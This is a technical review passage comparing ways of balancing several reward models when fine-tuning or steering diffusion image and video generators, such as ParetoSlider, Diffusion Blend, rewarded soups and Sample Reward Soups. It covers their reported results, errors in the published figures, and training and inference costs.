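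All the methods above give every user much the same balance, apart from Parrot's markers. ParetoSlider, the preference-conditioned model of Golan and colleagues, takes the weights as an input, so one network can serve many users. Training works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the training program draws a set of preference weights, usually with every possible set equally likely. It sometimes puts all the weight on one reward, or on just two if there are more, because a random draw would almost never land exactly on these extremes.
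2. The model receives the prompt and the weights and makes a group of images.
3. Every reward model scores every image. The program standardises each reward separately within the group, and the result is the image's advantage on that reward.
4. It computes a separate loss for each reward from these advantages.
5. It multiplies the losses by the preference weights, adds them up along with a penalty for departing from the base model, and updates the network.

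The loss comes from an earlier method called DiffusionNFT. The program adds noise to a generated image and compares the current network's prediction with that of a slowly updated older copy. A positive prediction mixes 90% of the old one with 10% of the new one, and a negative prediction goes equally far in the opposite direction. For reward i,

```
strength_i = 0.5 + 0.5 * advantage_i / 5        (kept between 0 and 1)
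loss_i     = strength_i * (error of positive prediction)^2
             + (1 - strength_i) * (error of negative prediction)^2
total      = w_1 * loss_1 + ... + w_m * loss_m
```

If the strength is above one half, the update makes the image more likely, and if it is below one half, less likely.

Golan and colleagues call this order of operations late scalarisation, because the rewards stay separate until the last step. However, adding the losses at that step is the same as computing one loss from the weighted sum of the advantages, because the two prediction errors are the same for every reward and the preference weights sum to one. This would fail only if an advantage went beyond the limit of 5, and a standardised score in a group of 24 images or fewer is never above 4.8. The benefit must therefore come from standardising each reward before combining them.

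### How a loud reward takes over the slider

Suppose again that aesthetics scores vary ten times as much as fidelity scores, and that the training program doesn't standardise them. The table shows how much influence fidelity has on the combined score when a user moves the slider:

| Requested weight on fidelity | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of influence | 0% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 100% |

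In the middle of the slider, the images all stay close to the aesthetic extreme, and most of the change happens in the last quarter. Both ends are correct, so a developer who checks only those will miss the problem.

Golan and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model to move between photorealism and sketches. Combining the rewards early gave a front of similar extent but with less evenly spaced points, and the intermediate images tended to collapse towards photorealism. The smooth Tchebycheff loss had the same tendency. Late scalarisation gave the most gradual transition.

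Standardising each reward separately also weakens the training signal at intermediate slider settings, most when the rewards conflict. With two equally weighted rewards, the standard deviation of the combined advantage is sqrt((1 + correlation)/2). This is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.5 for a correlation of -0.5, compared with 1 at either end of the slider.

### Feeding the weights into the network

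Golan and colleagues applied ParetoSlider to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for image generation, FluxKontext for instruction-based image editing, and LTX-2 for video generation. For each model, they trained LoRA adapters together with a small network that takes the preference weights as input. This network's output starts close to zero, so the model initially behaves like the base model.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the preference weights enter in two places. One small network turns them into a vector and adds it to the noise-level signal that every layer receives. Another produces a vector that each block of the generator scales by a factor it already uses and adds to its image features. LTX-2 uses the second method. In FluxKontext, the preference weights adjust the scale and shift of the text features instead.

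The choice of method affects how well the slider works. On the photorealism and sketch task, the fronts were well spread whether all blocks shared one vector or each block had its own. Adding the weights to the prompt as extra tokens gave weaker control, and the results leaned towards the dominant reward. A hybrid version had the same problem.

### What the ParetoSlider tests measured

For images, Golan and colleagues compared five slider settings with five fixed-weight models, Flow-Multi, and a language model that rewrote each prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or a blend. Each fixed-weight model started from the same checkpoint as ParetoSlider and trained for the same nine epochs. For editing, one reward measured how well the picture followed the instruction, and the other measured how much of the original it preserved. The editing baselines included changing the strength of the ordinary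 text or image guidance.

The supplement gives hypervolumes on 100 test prompts. Each score runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling across all the methods, and the measures differ from the rewards used in the main training:

| Method | Images: hypervolume | Non-dominated settings | Editing: hypervolume | Non-dominated settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 5 of 5 | 0.574 | 5 of 5 |
| Prompt rewriting | 0.827 | 2 of 3 | 0.459 | 3 of 3 |
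| Flow-Multi | 0.683 | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| Fixed-weight models | 0.435 | 2 of 5 | 0.516 | 4 of 5 |
| Text guidance | – | – | 0.561 | 3 of 4 |
| Image guidance | – | – | 0.395 | 1 of 4 |

ParetoSlider has the highest hypervolume in both tests, and each of its settings gives a distinct, useful trade-off. But its margin over the alternatives that need the least compute is small. Prompt rewriting, which needs no training, reaches 95% of ParetoSlider's hypervolume for images, and changing the text guidance reaches 98% for editing.

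The large lead over the fixed-weight models comes from an uneven comparison. Those models combined the rewards without first standardising each one, so a reward whose values varied widely could dominate, and they did collapse towards the dominant one. Standardising each reward separately in the fixed-weight runs would show how much of the lead comes from feeding the reward weights into the model.

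The two measures in the image test, photorealism and sketch, may also conflict less than their names suggest. Flow-Multi's single model covers 0.683 of the unit square, so it must score at least 0.683 on both. The photorealism measure is CLIPScore with a request for a photograph added to the prompt, and a picture can score fairly well on it by showing the right objects.

Golan and colleagues object to the extra models or computation that rewarded soups, Diffusion Blend and reward-gradient guidance need, but they did not test ParetoSlider against any of these methods. They also warn that one badly designed reward can distort the whole range of trade-offs. For example, a sketch reward that gives high scores to grey pictures would teach the model to remove colour instead of drawing lines. In their tests, two different sketch rewards led to visibly different styles.

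### Conditioning on reward levels or on users

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) introduce the rewards much earlier, when the model first learns to generate images. They score each of 16 million training images with seven reward models, sort the scores into levels, and give the network these levels alongside the caption. The network learns what images with each combination of levels look like, without reinforcement learning. When generating an image, the user requests a level for each reward. To strengthen the effect, the sampler starts from the prediction for low levels and extrapolates past the prediction for the requested ones.

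Unlike preference weights, these levels don't have to sum to one, so a user can ask for the maximum on every reward, which is MIRO's default. When two rewards conflict, though, few training images will have high levels of both, so the network has little to learn from.

Lowering one target can therefore help. With every reward target at its maximum, a MIRO model trained partly on synthetic captions scored 68 out of 100 on GenEval. Reducing only the aesthetic target to 0.625 of its maximum raised this to 75 but lowered the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24. A similar model trained only on real captions and conditioned on aesthetics alone scored 33 on GenEval, compared with 57 for MIRO with real captions and 52 for the same network without rewards.

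PPD, which Dang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces explicit weights with a description of the user. Golan and colleagues explain that a vision-language model takes a few pairs of images the user has compared and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's taste. The generator takes this embedding as input and can interpolate between users. This suits people who can't express their taste as weights, but the range of control depends on the users in the training data, and users can't directly ask for 70% fidelity and 30% aesthetics.

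*Premier* (2026) also learns an embedding for each training user. For a new user, it keeps those embeddings fixed and learns only how to combine them, which is more stable when the user has provided few examples.

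## What the direct comparisons found

The published comparisons conflict on whether it is better to tune models or steer an untuned one. Cheng and colleagues found that blending tuned models beat two sampling-time methods by a wide margin, while Yao and colleagues found that their sampling-time method, Sample Reward Soups, beat averaged tuned models. The outcome of such a comparison also depends on how the Pareto front is measured.

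### How to judge a front and a control

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is a good example because it includes both ends of the range. They tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for ImageReward and another for VILA, both on prompts from the GenEval benchmark, then tested every method on 700 new prompts from the benchmark's own generator. In the table, w is the weight on ImageReward, and VILA gets the rest. Each cell gives the ImageReward score, then the VILA score. "Random blending" is the variant that draws one adapter per step. The base model scores -0.20 on ImageReward and -0.04 on VILA.

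| Method | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | -0.19, 0.83 | -0.05, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.01 |
| Random blending | -0.19, 0.83 | -0.07, 0.69 | 0.19, 0.37 | 0.25, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.01 |
| Soup | -0.19, 0.83 | -0.21, 0.54 | -0.09, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.26, 0.01 |
| CoDe | -0.03, 0.07 | -0.07, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.12, -0.05 | 0.12, -0.09 |
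| Gradient guidance | 0.03, 0.52 | 0.02, 0.44 | -0.35, 0.27 | -0.41, 0.10 | -0.20, -0.06 |

Blending and the soup use the same single tuned model at each end point, so they differ only in between. With the base model's scores as the reference point, blending has a hypervolume of 0.235 and the soup 0.064, a ratio of 3.7. With (-1, -1) as the reference point, the values are 2.14 and 1.97, and blending's lead shrinks to 9%. The lead shrinks because the more distant reference point adds a large area that both fronts cover.

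Each setting can be compared, without a reference point, with choosing one of the two tuned models at random for each image. At w = 0.5, this random choice would average 0.04 on ImageReward and 0.42 on VILA. Blending scores higher than the random choice on both rewards at all three intermediate settings, though only slightly higher on VILA at w = 0.8. The soup scores lower than the random choice on both rewards at all three settings, so linear mode connectivity fails here.

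A front also doesn't show whether the user's control works. Raising the weight on a reward should raise that reward, and by a similar amount for each step of the slider. Gradient guidance meets the first requirement for VILA but not for ImageReward, which is lower with guidance by ImageReward alone (w = 1) than by VILA alone (w = 0). The w = 0 setting scores highest on both rewards, so it dominates the other four. CoDe's setting at w = 0 also dominates its setting at w = 0.2.

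To check how evenly the scores change along the slider, we can measure how far each has moved from its value at one end to its value at the other. Halfway along, blending has gained 71% of the available ImageReward and lost 44% of the available VILA, while the soup has gained 22% and lost 76%.

Every score in a table of this kind comes from a reward that the methods were optimising, so a method that exploits a reward model's flaws looks as good as one that makes better pictures. Scoring the same images with other reward models helps to distinguish the two. Average scores also don't show whether the images for one prompt all look alike. A developer can measure that separately, for instance by averaging the distance between the images' embeddings.

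### Diffusion Blend on colour prompts

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 25 prompts in the colour category of DrawBench, a standard prompt collection, with an alpha of 0.1. In an early version of the paper, they tested the models on 25 new prompts written by GPT-4, such as "A purple hat and a black clock", with 32 images per prompt and the same random seeds for every method. CoDe used 20 candidates and blocks of five steps.

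| Method | w = 0.2: ImageReward | VILA | w = 0.5: ImageReward | VILA | w = 0.8: ImageReward | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | -0.15 | 0.22 | -0.15 | 0.22 | -0.15 |
| Fixed-weight models | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.90 | -0.14 |
| Blending | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Soup | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.65 | -0.12 |
| CoDe | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.66 | -0.07 |
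| Gradient guidance | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Blending scores higher than the soup, CoDe and gradient guidance on both rewards at every setting. Its weighted rewards are 0.52, 0.51 and 0.67, compared with 0.51, 0.55 and 0.69 for the fixed-weight models. Cheng and colleagues treat fixed-weight training as an upper limit, but blending slightly exceeds it at w = 0.2, presumably because that model was imperfectly trained.

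The two sampling methods are weak on different rewards. At w = 0.2, CoDe raises ImageReward almost as much as blending does but raises VILA by only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for blending. Gradient guidance raises VILA but hardly changes ImageReward, whatever the user asks for.

The results carry over well from training prompts to new ones. At w = 0.5, blending gained 0.49 on ImageReward and 0.50 on VILA with the training prompts, and 0.48 and 0.47 with the new ones. But the new prompts follow the same pattern of colours and objects, so this is little evidence of how the tuned models would handle a long description of a street scene.

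The published version of the paper replaces the 25 new prompts with 1,000, which GPT-4 wrote in the same style. At w = 0.5, blending scores 0.27 on ImageReward and 0.21 on VILA, while the soup scores -0.12 and -0.04. A random choice between the two tuned models would average 0.11 and 0.15, so the soup again does worse than random choice on both rewards, although it still improves on the base model.

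The paper's early version reports that blending outperforms the soup by a factor of 2.43 at w = 0.5, which it calculates by dividing one method's weighted reward by the other's. The zero point of these rewards is arbitrary, so the ratio is too. Comparing gains over the base model gives 2.7 instead. The later version states that blending's gain is 1.95 times that of CoDe and 1.33 times that of gradient guidance. The scores in its table give about 1.35 for CoDe and 2.0 for gradient guidance, so the two figures appear to have been swapped.

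### Why the soup may have done so badly

These soups are much worse than those in earlier work. The even mixture of AlignProp adapters kept 71% and 85% of the gaps between its parents, and the quadratic model of rewards predicts 75%. Here, the share of each tuned model's gain that survives in the soup is close to the square of its coefficient:

| Coefficient of the tuned model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
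|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient squared | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| VILA gain kept (GenEval) | 67% | 29% | 13% |
| ImageReward gain kept (GenEval) | 70% | 24% | -2% |
| Compressibility gain kept (colour prompts) | 63% | 24% | 12% |

Averaging LoRA factors separately would produce this pattern, because it scales each adapter's own contribution by the square of its coefficient. Cheng and colleagues used LoRA adapters and write that they averaged the parameters of the U-Net (the denoising network), which could describe either this faulty merge or a correct one.

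A correct merge could also produce this pattern if a reward responds weakly to a half-strength adapter and strongly to a full-strength one. The tuning was also heavier than in the original rewarded-soup experiment, and models that move further from the base are harder to average. Cheng and colleagues needed about 96,000 newly generated samples for the colour prompts, while the original experiment trained on a fixed set of images. Until someone repeats the test with a verified merge, it's safer to read these results as strong evidence for blending than as strong evidence against soups.

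### One prompt on SDXL

Cheng and colleagues also tuned the larger generator SDXL on the single prompt "an orange colored sandwich" and tested it on the same prompt with 64 random seeds. The base model scored -1.05 on ImageReward and 0.01 on VILA.

| Method | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | -0.34, 0.70 | -0.10, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.42 |
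| Random blending | -0.34, 0.70 | -0.09, 0.64 | 0.20, 0.56 | 0.39, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| Soup | -0.34, 0.70 | -0.21, 0.50 | -0.10, 0.27 | 0.23, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| CoDe | -0.87, 0.18 | -0.89, 0.16 | -0.89, 0.16 | -0.89, 0.15 | -0.88, 0.16 |
| Gradient guidance | -0.87, 0.32 | -0.84, 0.29 | -0.83, 0.21 | -1.07, 0.16 | -0.82, 0.15 |

Blending's scores change steadily from those of one single-reward model to those of the other. The soup's VILA score falls to 0.27 in the middle and then rises, so the ImageReward model alone scores higher on both rewards than the soup does at w = 0.5 and w = 0.7.

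CoDe's scores barely move. ImageReward changes by only 0.02 over the slider's whole range, which is too little to be useful. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SDXL's decoder is more sensitive to noise in the predicted clean images, which would make scores computed early in sampling unreliable.

This test favours tuning more than any of the other tests does, because the tuned models had trained for about 2,000 epochs on the same prompt they were tested on. It shows that blending works on a larger network, but not that SDXL tuned in this way would handle other prompts.

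### Compressibility against aesthetics

ImageReward and VILA don't conflict very strongly, so for a harder test, Cheng and colleagues tuned a model for JPEG compressibility, which favours smooth images with little detail, and combined it with the VILA model. They left out gradient guidance because compressibility has no gradient. In this table, w is the weight on compressibility, the scores come from the 1,000 colour prompts, and the weighted reward can be calculated from the two scores beside it.

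| Method | w | Compressibility | VILA | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Soup | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CoDe | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Blending | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Soup | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CoDe | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Blending | 0.8 | 1.35 | -0.18 | 1.04 |
| Soup | 0.8 | 0.93 | -0.13 | 0.72 |
| CoDe | 0.8 | 0.37 | -0.01 | 0.29 |

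The paper prints 0.88 for blending's weighted reward at w = 0.8, but 0.8 × 1.35 - 0.2 × 0.18 is 1.04, so the printed figure understates blending's lead. (Some of the printed values at w = 0.2 are also slightly off.)

The paper also exaggerates the conflict. It reports that the base model's VILA score fell from 0.48 to -0.40 after tuning for compressibility. In the main results table, however, the base model scores -0.14 on VILA, and 0.48 is close to the score of the model tuned on VILA. The real fall is probably about 0.26, not 0.88.

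At equal weights, blending keeps about two thirds of the gain in compressibility and still improves on the base model's VILA score by about 0.3. At w = 0.8, blending has the highest weighted reward of the three methods but the lowest VILA score, so it no longer beats the other two on both rewards. Compressibility spans a wider range than VILA, so the weighted reward mostly reflects compressibility at higher values of w.

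### From two rewards to four

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of adding rewards by starting with equal weights on ImageReward and VILA, then adding compressibility, and then PickScore. The table shows the mean gain over the base model across all rewards in use, except in the last column, which averages only the ImageReward and VILA gains.

| Rewards | Blending | Random blending | Soup | Blending, first two rewards only |
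|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that blending's improvements remain stable as the number of rewards grows. The mean gain is stable, but largely because compressibility has a wide scale and contributes a gain of 0.75 when it is added. The average gain on the original two rewards falls by about a third. Some of this fall is unavoidable, since each reward's weight drops from a half to a third and then to a quarter. The test can't show how much, because it doesn't include a fixed-weight model trained on all the rewards.

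The soup's mean gain falls from 0.14 to 0.05. With three rewards, its compressibility gain is 9% of the tuned model's, again close to the squared coefficient, which is 11%. With four, both figures are 6%. If the merge did average the LoRA factors separately, a correct merge would lose less as rewards are added.

Random blending achieves about the same average gain as full blending but divides it differently between the rewards. With two equally weighted rewards, random blending gains 0.58 on ImageReward and 0.31 on VILA, while full blending gains 0.54 and 0.38. The GenEval results tend to show the same pattern at equal weights. The balance may change because the random choice of adapter matters more for VILA, which depends on fine detail.

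A separate test used ImageReward, VILA and PickScore with four weightings, on 25 prompts with 30 seeds each. At every weighting, blending improved all three rewards more than the soup, CoDe or gradient guidance did.

### Sample Reward Soups against averaged models

Yao and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about sampling and tuning. They compared Sample Reward Soups with soups of Stable Diffusion 1.5 models tuned with AlignProp or with one of two reinforcement-learning methods, DDPO and TDPO. They tuned the models on 45 animal names or on 750 captions from the Human Preference Dataset, and tested all the methods on prompts outside the training set.

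Sample Reward Soups reached a better Pareto front than all three soups when Yao and colleagues paired an aesthetic score with compressibility, with HPSv2 and with PickScore. Its front was also better when they combined the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore, using 13 weightings. They plot the fronts but don't report hypervolumes, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The hypervolumes they do report, for the comparison with ordinary weighted-sum guidance, use reference points slightly below the worst result in each test. For compressibility, the reference point is -180, while most of the guided samples score above -120. As in the GenEval example, a low reference point makes two fronts look more alike, which could partly explain why the two methods reach comparable hypervolumes.

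Yao and colleagues also scored the images with rewards that the methods had not optimised. The table shows CLIP scores, which measure how well the images match the text, at different weights on the aesthetic score. The base model scores 0.259 in the test with compressibility and 0.257 in the test with HPSv2.

| Method | With compressibility: weight 0 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 1 | With HPSv2: weight 0 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 1 |
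|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Reward Soups | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.232 |
| AlignProp soup | 0.184 | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.263 | 0.264 | 0.217 |
| TDPO soup | 0.238 | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.266 | 0.113 |
| DDPO soup | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.258 | 0.252 | 0.224 |

The clearest failures are single tuned models. TDPO's aesthetic model scores 0.113, which means its pictures have little to do with their prompts, and AlignProp's compressibility model falls to 0.184. At a weight of 0.4, both soups return to near the base model's score. A soup can therefore follow prompts better than the tuned models it combines, because averaging weakens each over-tuned adapter.

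Sampling can have the same problem. When Sample Reward Soups follows only the aesthetic score, its CLIP score drops from 0.257 to 0.232. The test with PickScore repeats this setting and gives 0.224. The tuned models score the same in both tests, so the gap between 0.232 and 0.224 probably reflects randomness in the sampler. Differences of less than about 0.01 in this table are therefore too small to rank the methods, and most of the differences at a weight of 0.4 are that small.

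The other held-out scores are mixed. In the tests with HPSv2 and PickScore, each preference model scored images optimised for the other, and Sample Reward Soups came first at all six weightings in both tests. That is a real advantage, although the two models probably share some flaws because both model human preference. In the test with compressibility, the DDPO soup had a higher HPSv2 score than Sample Reward Soups at five of the six weightings. At a weight of 0.2 on aesthetics, for example, the DDPO soup scored 0.256, compared with 0.242 for Sample Reward Soups and 0.273 for the base model. Sample Reward Soups made the images more compressible, but people would probably like them less.

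Sample Reward Soups mainly criticizes the tuned models for losing diversity. When they were tuned for aesthetics, pictures of different animals ended up with similar backgrounds, while the paper's own method kept more variety. The sample images given as evidence clearly show the repetition, but they don't measure how much variety each method lost or show whether a lighter soup of the tuned weights would have kept it.

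How strongly the models were tuned seriously complicates this comparison. All three methods eventually collapsed on the animal prompts and produced meaningless images, so Yao and colleagues used earlier checkpoints. For aesthetics and compressibility, respectively, they used DDPO checkpoints from epochs 130 and 80, and stopped AlignProp after 6 and 2 epochs. This is reasonable, but AlignProp's compressibility model had already lost much of its ability to match the prompt by then. Stopping earlier or penalizing departure from the base model more strongly might have produced a better soup.

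Sample Reward Soups also beat fixed-weight training on the aesthetic score and compressibility at six weightings, so its advantage doesn't come only from the damage done by averaging fine-tuned weights. It also beat Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model to take the desired reward values as part of the prompt, and a soup of models tuned on preference pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it beat a soup of models tuned with Flow-GRPO. On SDXL, it improved on the base model, but was not compared with any other method.

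### MSDDA's comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested MSDDA, their method of multiplying Gaussian steps, on the same 25 new colour prompts that Cheng and colleagues used in their early version. They left out Diffusion Blend, on the grounds that it needs models with identical noise settings and theirs were different. Because the prompts, rewards and number of images are the same, we can still put the two sets of results side by side:

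| Method | w = 0.2: ImageReward | VILA | w = 0.5: ImageReward | VILA | w = 0.8: ImageReward | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDDA | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Diffusion Blend is ahead on all six scores. This doesn't show that its rule is better, because each group tuned its own models, and Zhang and colleagues' ImageReward model may just have been weaker. But the result doesn't support the idea that removing the approximation error improves images. A fair test would apply both rules to the same pair of tuned models.

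The baselines also reuse earlier results. Zhang and colleagues state that they took the scores for CoDe and gradient guidance from Cheng and colleagues' paper. Their six scores for the soup probably come from there too, since they match that paper's to two decimal places, and a soup of newly tuned models would hardly match so exactly. If so, MSDDA and the soup it beats were built from different tuned models, and the comparison mixes the effects of the combination rule and the tuning.

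MSDDA's lead also depends on w. At w = 0.5, its weighted reward is 0.44, compared with 0.31 for CoDe and 0.21 for the soup. At w = 0.8, the rewards are 0.52 for MSDDA, 0.51 for CoDe and 0.50 for the soup. The three methods are effectively tied at w = 0.8, because the comparison uses only 25 prompts and has no error bars.

### Why sampling wins in some tests and tuning in others

The prompts explain part of the disagreement. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often gets unusual colours wrong, and Zhang and colleagues give a purple dog and a blue apple as examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model draws a blue apple in one attempt out of 50. Twenty independent candidates then include a blue apple only 33% of the time. The rest of the time, a search has no blue apple to select. Tuning can make blue apples common. A prompt such as "cheetah" is much easier for the base model, so a search can select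 for prettier or simpler pictures.

The search budgets were also very different. With 50 denoising steps, CoDe's settings would mean scoring 200 candidates per image, or 400 reward queries for two rewards. Sample Reward Soups used 10,200 queries for six weightings, an average of 1,700 per image. It also estimated a direction from all 30 candidates at each step instead of keeping the best one. CoDe's poor VILA scores are therefore evidence about a small search that can only choose among continuations the base model generates.

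The gradient baseline was also weak. On GenEval, guiding by ImageReward alone left the ImageReward score unchanged at -0.20. The baseline used DAS's step-dependent gradient scaling, but it also normalised the gradients and had no particle weights to correct its errors. DAS itself, which uses tempered particles, beat two rewarded soups in Kim and colleagues' tests, so this baseline's failure shouldn't count against gradient-based sampling in general.

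The tuned models varied just as much in quality. Cheng and colleagues penalised departures from the base model during tuning, and their models still improved the rewards on new prompts of the same kind. Yao and colleagues started from models that were close to collapse. A sampler has an advantage over a model that has begun to ignore its prompts, but more careful tuning would reduce that advantage.

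The way of combining the tuned models also matters. On the 1,000 colour prompts, blending the same two adapters gained more than three times as much as averaging their weights. Yao and colleagues compared their sampler with soups and with a few models trained on several rewards, but not with blending. Cheng and colleagues compared blending with CoDe and plain gradient guidance, but not with DAS or Sample Reward Soups. None of these tests therefore compares the strongest sampling methods with the strongest way of combining tuned models.

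## What it costs to change the weights or add a reward

After deployment, users will change the reward weights, and developers may add a reward, replace a flawed reward model or switch to a better base model. Sampling-time methods need no training for any of these changes, but they use far more computation per image and are much slower than fine-tuned models. Most of these changes require new training runs for fine-tuned models.

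In the table, M is the number of rewards, L is the number of trade-offs the developer wants to offer, and N is the number of candidates in a search such as CoDe. K is the number of trade-offs that give some weight to the new or replaced reward.

| | Gradient guidance | Search | Soup | Blending | Fixed-weight models | Preference-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs at the start | 0 | 0 | M | M | L | 1 |
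| New runs: different balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 per new balance | 0 |
| New runs: added reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | K | 1 |
| New runs: replaced reward model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | K | 1 |
| New runs: replaced base model | 0 | 0 | M | M | L | 1 |
| Adapters in storage | 0 | 0 | M | M | L | 1 |
| Tuned networks per image | 0 | 0 | 1 (merged) | M | 1 | 1 |
| Reward models in memory | M | M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
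| Network evaluations per step | 1, plus backpropagation | N | 1 | M (1 if drawn at random) | 1 | 1 |

Some of the zeros leave out the time it can take to choose a soup's coefficients. Setting them equal to the preference weights takes no extra time, but choosing them by validation does. Making 1,000 test images with each of 11 soups would take about 17 hours at 5.46 seconds per image. This only has to be done once, because each soup's score for any preference weights can be calculated from its average on every reward.

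To add a reward to a soup or blend, a developer keeps the existing adapters and tunes one more from the same base model with the same KL weight. A preference-conditioned model is harder to extend. Its input has one number per reward, so the layer that reads it has to grow, and the network has to learn the new trade-offs with all the reward models running. The developer could start from the old adapter and set the new connections to zero, so that the old settings give the same images at the start of training. Golan and colleagues did not test this.

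After replacing a reward model, the developer also has to rescale the rewards again, even for a method that needs no training.

Adapters usually have to be retrained for a new base model. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that 78.7% of 874 adapters on Alibaba's image generation service appeared with only one base model. This figure reflects how people used the adapters, and some might have worked with other base models. Sampling-time methods avoid the retraining, but their settings may not carry over to a new base model, as CoDe's nearly constant scores on SDXL suggest.

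### Seconds per image

Cheng and colleagues timed the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards. The last column shows how long a user would wait for ten images from one prompt, each with a different balance between the rewards.

| Method | Seconds per image | Relative to the base model | Ten balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, soup or fixed-weight model | 5.46 | 1 | 55 seconds |
| Random blending | 5.64 | 1.03 | 56 seconds |
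| Blending | 11.11 | 2.03 | 1.9 minutes |
| Gradient guidance | 121.58 | 22 | 20 minutes |
| CoDe | 185.26 | 34 | 31 minutes |

(For the base model itself, the last column has no meaning, and for fixed-weight models it assumes that all ten already exist.)

Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same ratio for blending two models, 10.14 seconds compared with 5.08. They took their times for CoDe and gradient guidance from Cheng and colleagues, so those two figures come from a single set of measurements.

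If each additional model adds the same 5.65 seconds, blending takes about 17 seconds with three rewards and 22 with four. The sampler can skip any model whose preference weight is zero. Changing the strength of the tilt as well as the balance requires one more evaluation per step, for the base model.

The models' predictions at a given step don't depend on each other, so a developer could run them on separate GPUs. *LegoDiffusion* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for serving image generators, does this with the two predictions that ordinary prompt guidance needs, one with the prompt and one without. Using two GPUs made generation up to 1.9 times faster. Blending could shorten the wait similarly, but the total computation would stay the same.

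Normalising the gradients accounts for part of the compute that gradient guidance needs. With a plain weighted sum, the sampler can add the rewards first and backpropagate the total through the decoder and the diffusion network once per step. Cheng and colleagues divide each gradient by its own length, which requires backpropagating each reward separately, so every new reward adds another full backward pass per step.

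CoDe's time should grow more slowly with the number of rewards. If it used 50 steps, denoising 20 candidates would take about 109 seconds at the base model's speed. That leaves 76 seconds for decoding and scoring 200 predicted images, and adding another reward would increase only the scoring time.

Golan and colleagues describe the overhead of their preference-conditioned model as negligible. Their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 also makes good images without ordinary prompt guidance because it was given a warm start on two general rewards. The sampler can therefore skip the prediction made without the prompt, which roughly halves the computation. Other tuned models could benefit from the same warm start.

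### Training budgets

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each reward combination, so their figure of about 96,000 generated images for the colour prompts appears to be per model. Training on GenEval took a similar number of images.

For SDXL, the paper reports roughly 2,000 epochs over 72 A100 GPU hours. This total appears with the training curves for both rewards, and it is unclear whether it covers one model or both, so each reward took either 36 or 72 GPU hours. Since this training used only one prompt, a general-purpose SDXL model would probably need many more.

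Epoch counts are a poor measure of training compute. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their models for 8,000 epochs on one H100 GPU, while Golan and colleagues trained each of theirs for nine, after a six-epoch warm start, so an epoch clearly involves very different amounts of work in the two papers. The counts are still useful for comparing models within Golan and colleagues' paper, where five fixed-weight models took 45 epochs in total and the preference-conditioned model took nine. Including the warm start they all share, the totals are 51 and 15.

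Tuning two models requires 192,000 training images, which would take about 291 hours to generate at 5.46 seconds each. Blending the tuned models saves 174 seconds per image compared with CoDe and 110 compared with gradient guidance, so it would make up for those hours after about 6,000 or 9,500 images, respectively. Alibaba's service averaged 1,118 requests a day in the trace that Zhang, Liao and colleagues analysed, and at that rate it would reach either number within nine days. This estimate leaves out the time spent updating the network, which would raise both image counts, but generating the training images in batches would lower them.

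By the same reasoning, a fixed-weight model can be the better choice for one very popular balance. Blending two models adds 5.65 seconds per image. After about 93,000 images, this extra time equals the generation time for one more training run. Beyond that, a fixed-weight model would take less time overall than full blending, though random blending adds almost no time.

### Three rewards, ten trade-offs, then a fourth reward

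Suppose a developer starts with three rewards and ten trade-offs, then adds a fourth reward and wants ten new trade-offs that include it. The last column assumes 96,000 images per run.

| Method | Runs at the start | Runs for the fourth reward | Total runs | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight models | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,920,000 |
| Soup | 3 | 1 | 4 | 384,000 |
| Blending | 3 | 1 | 4 | 384,000 |
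| Preference-conditioned model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 192,000 |
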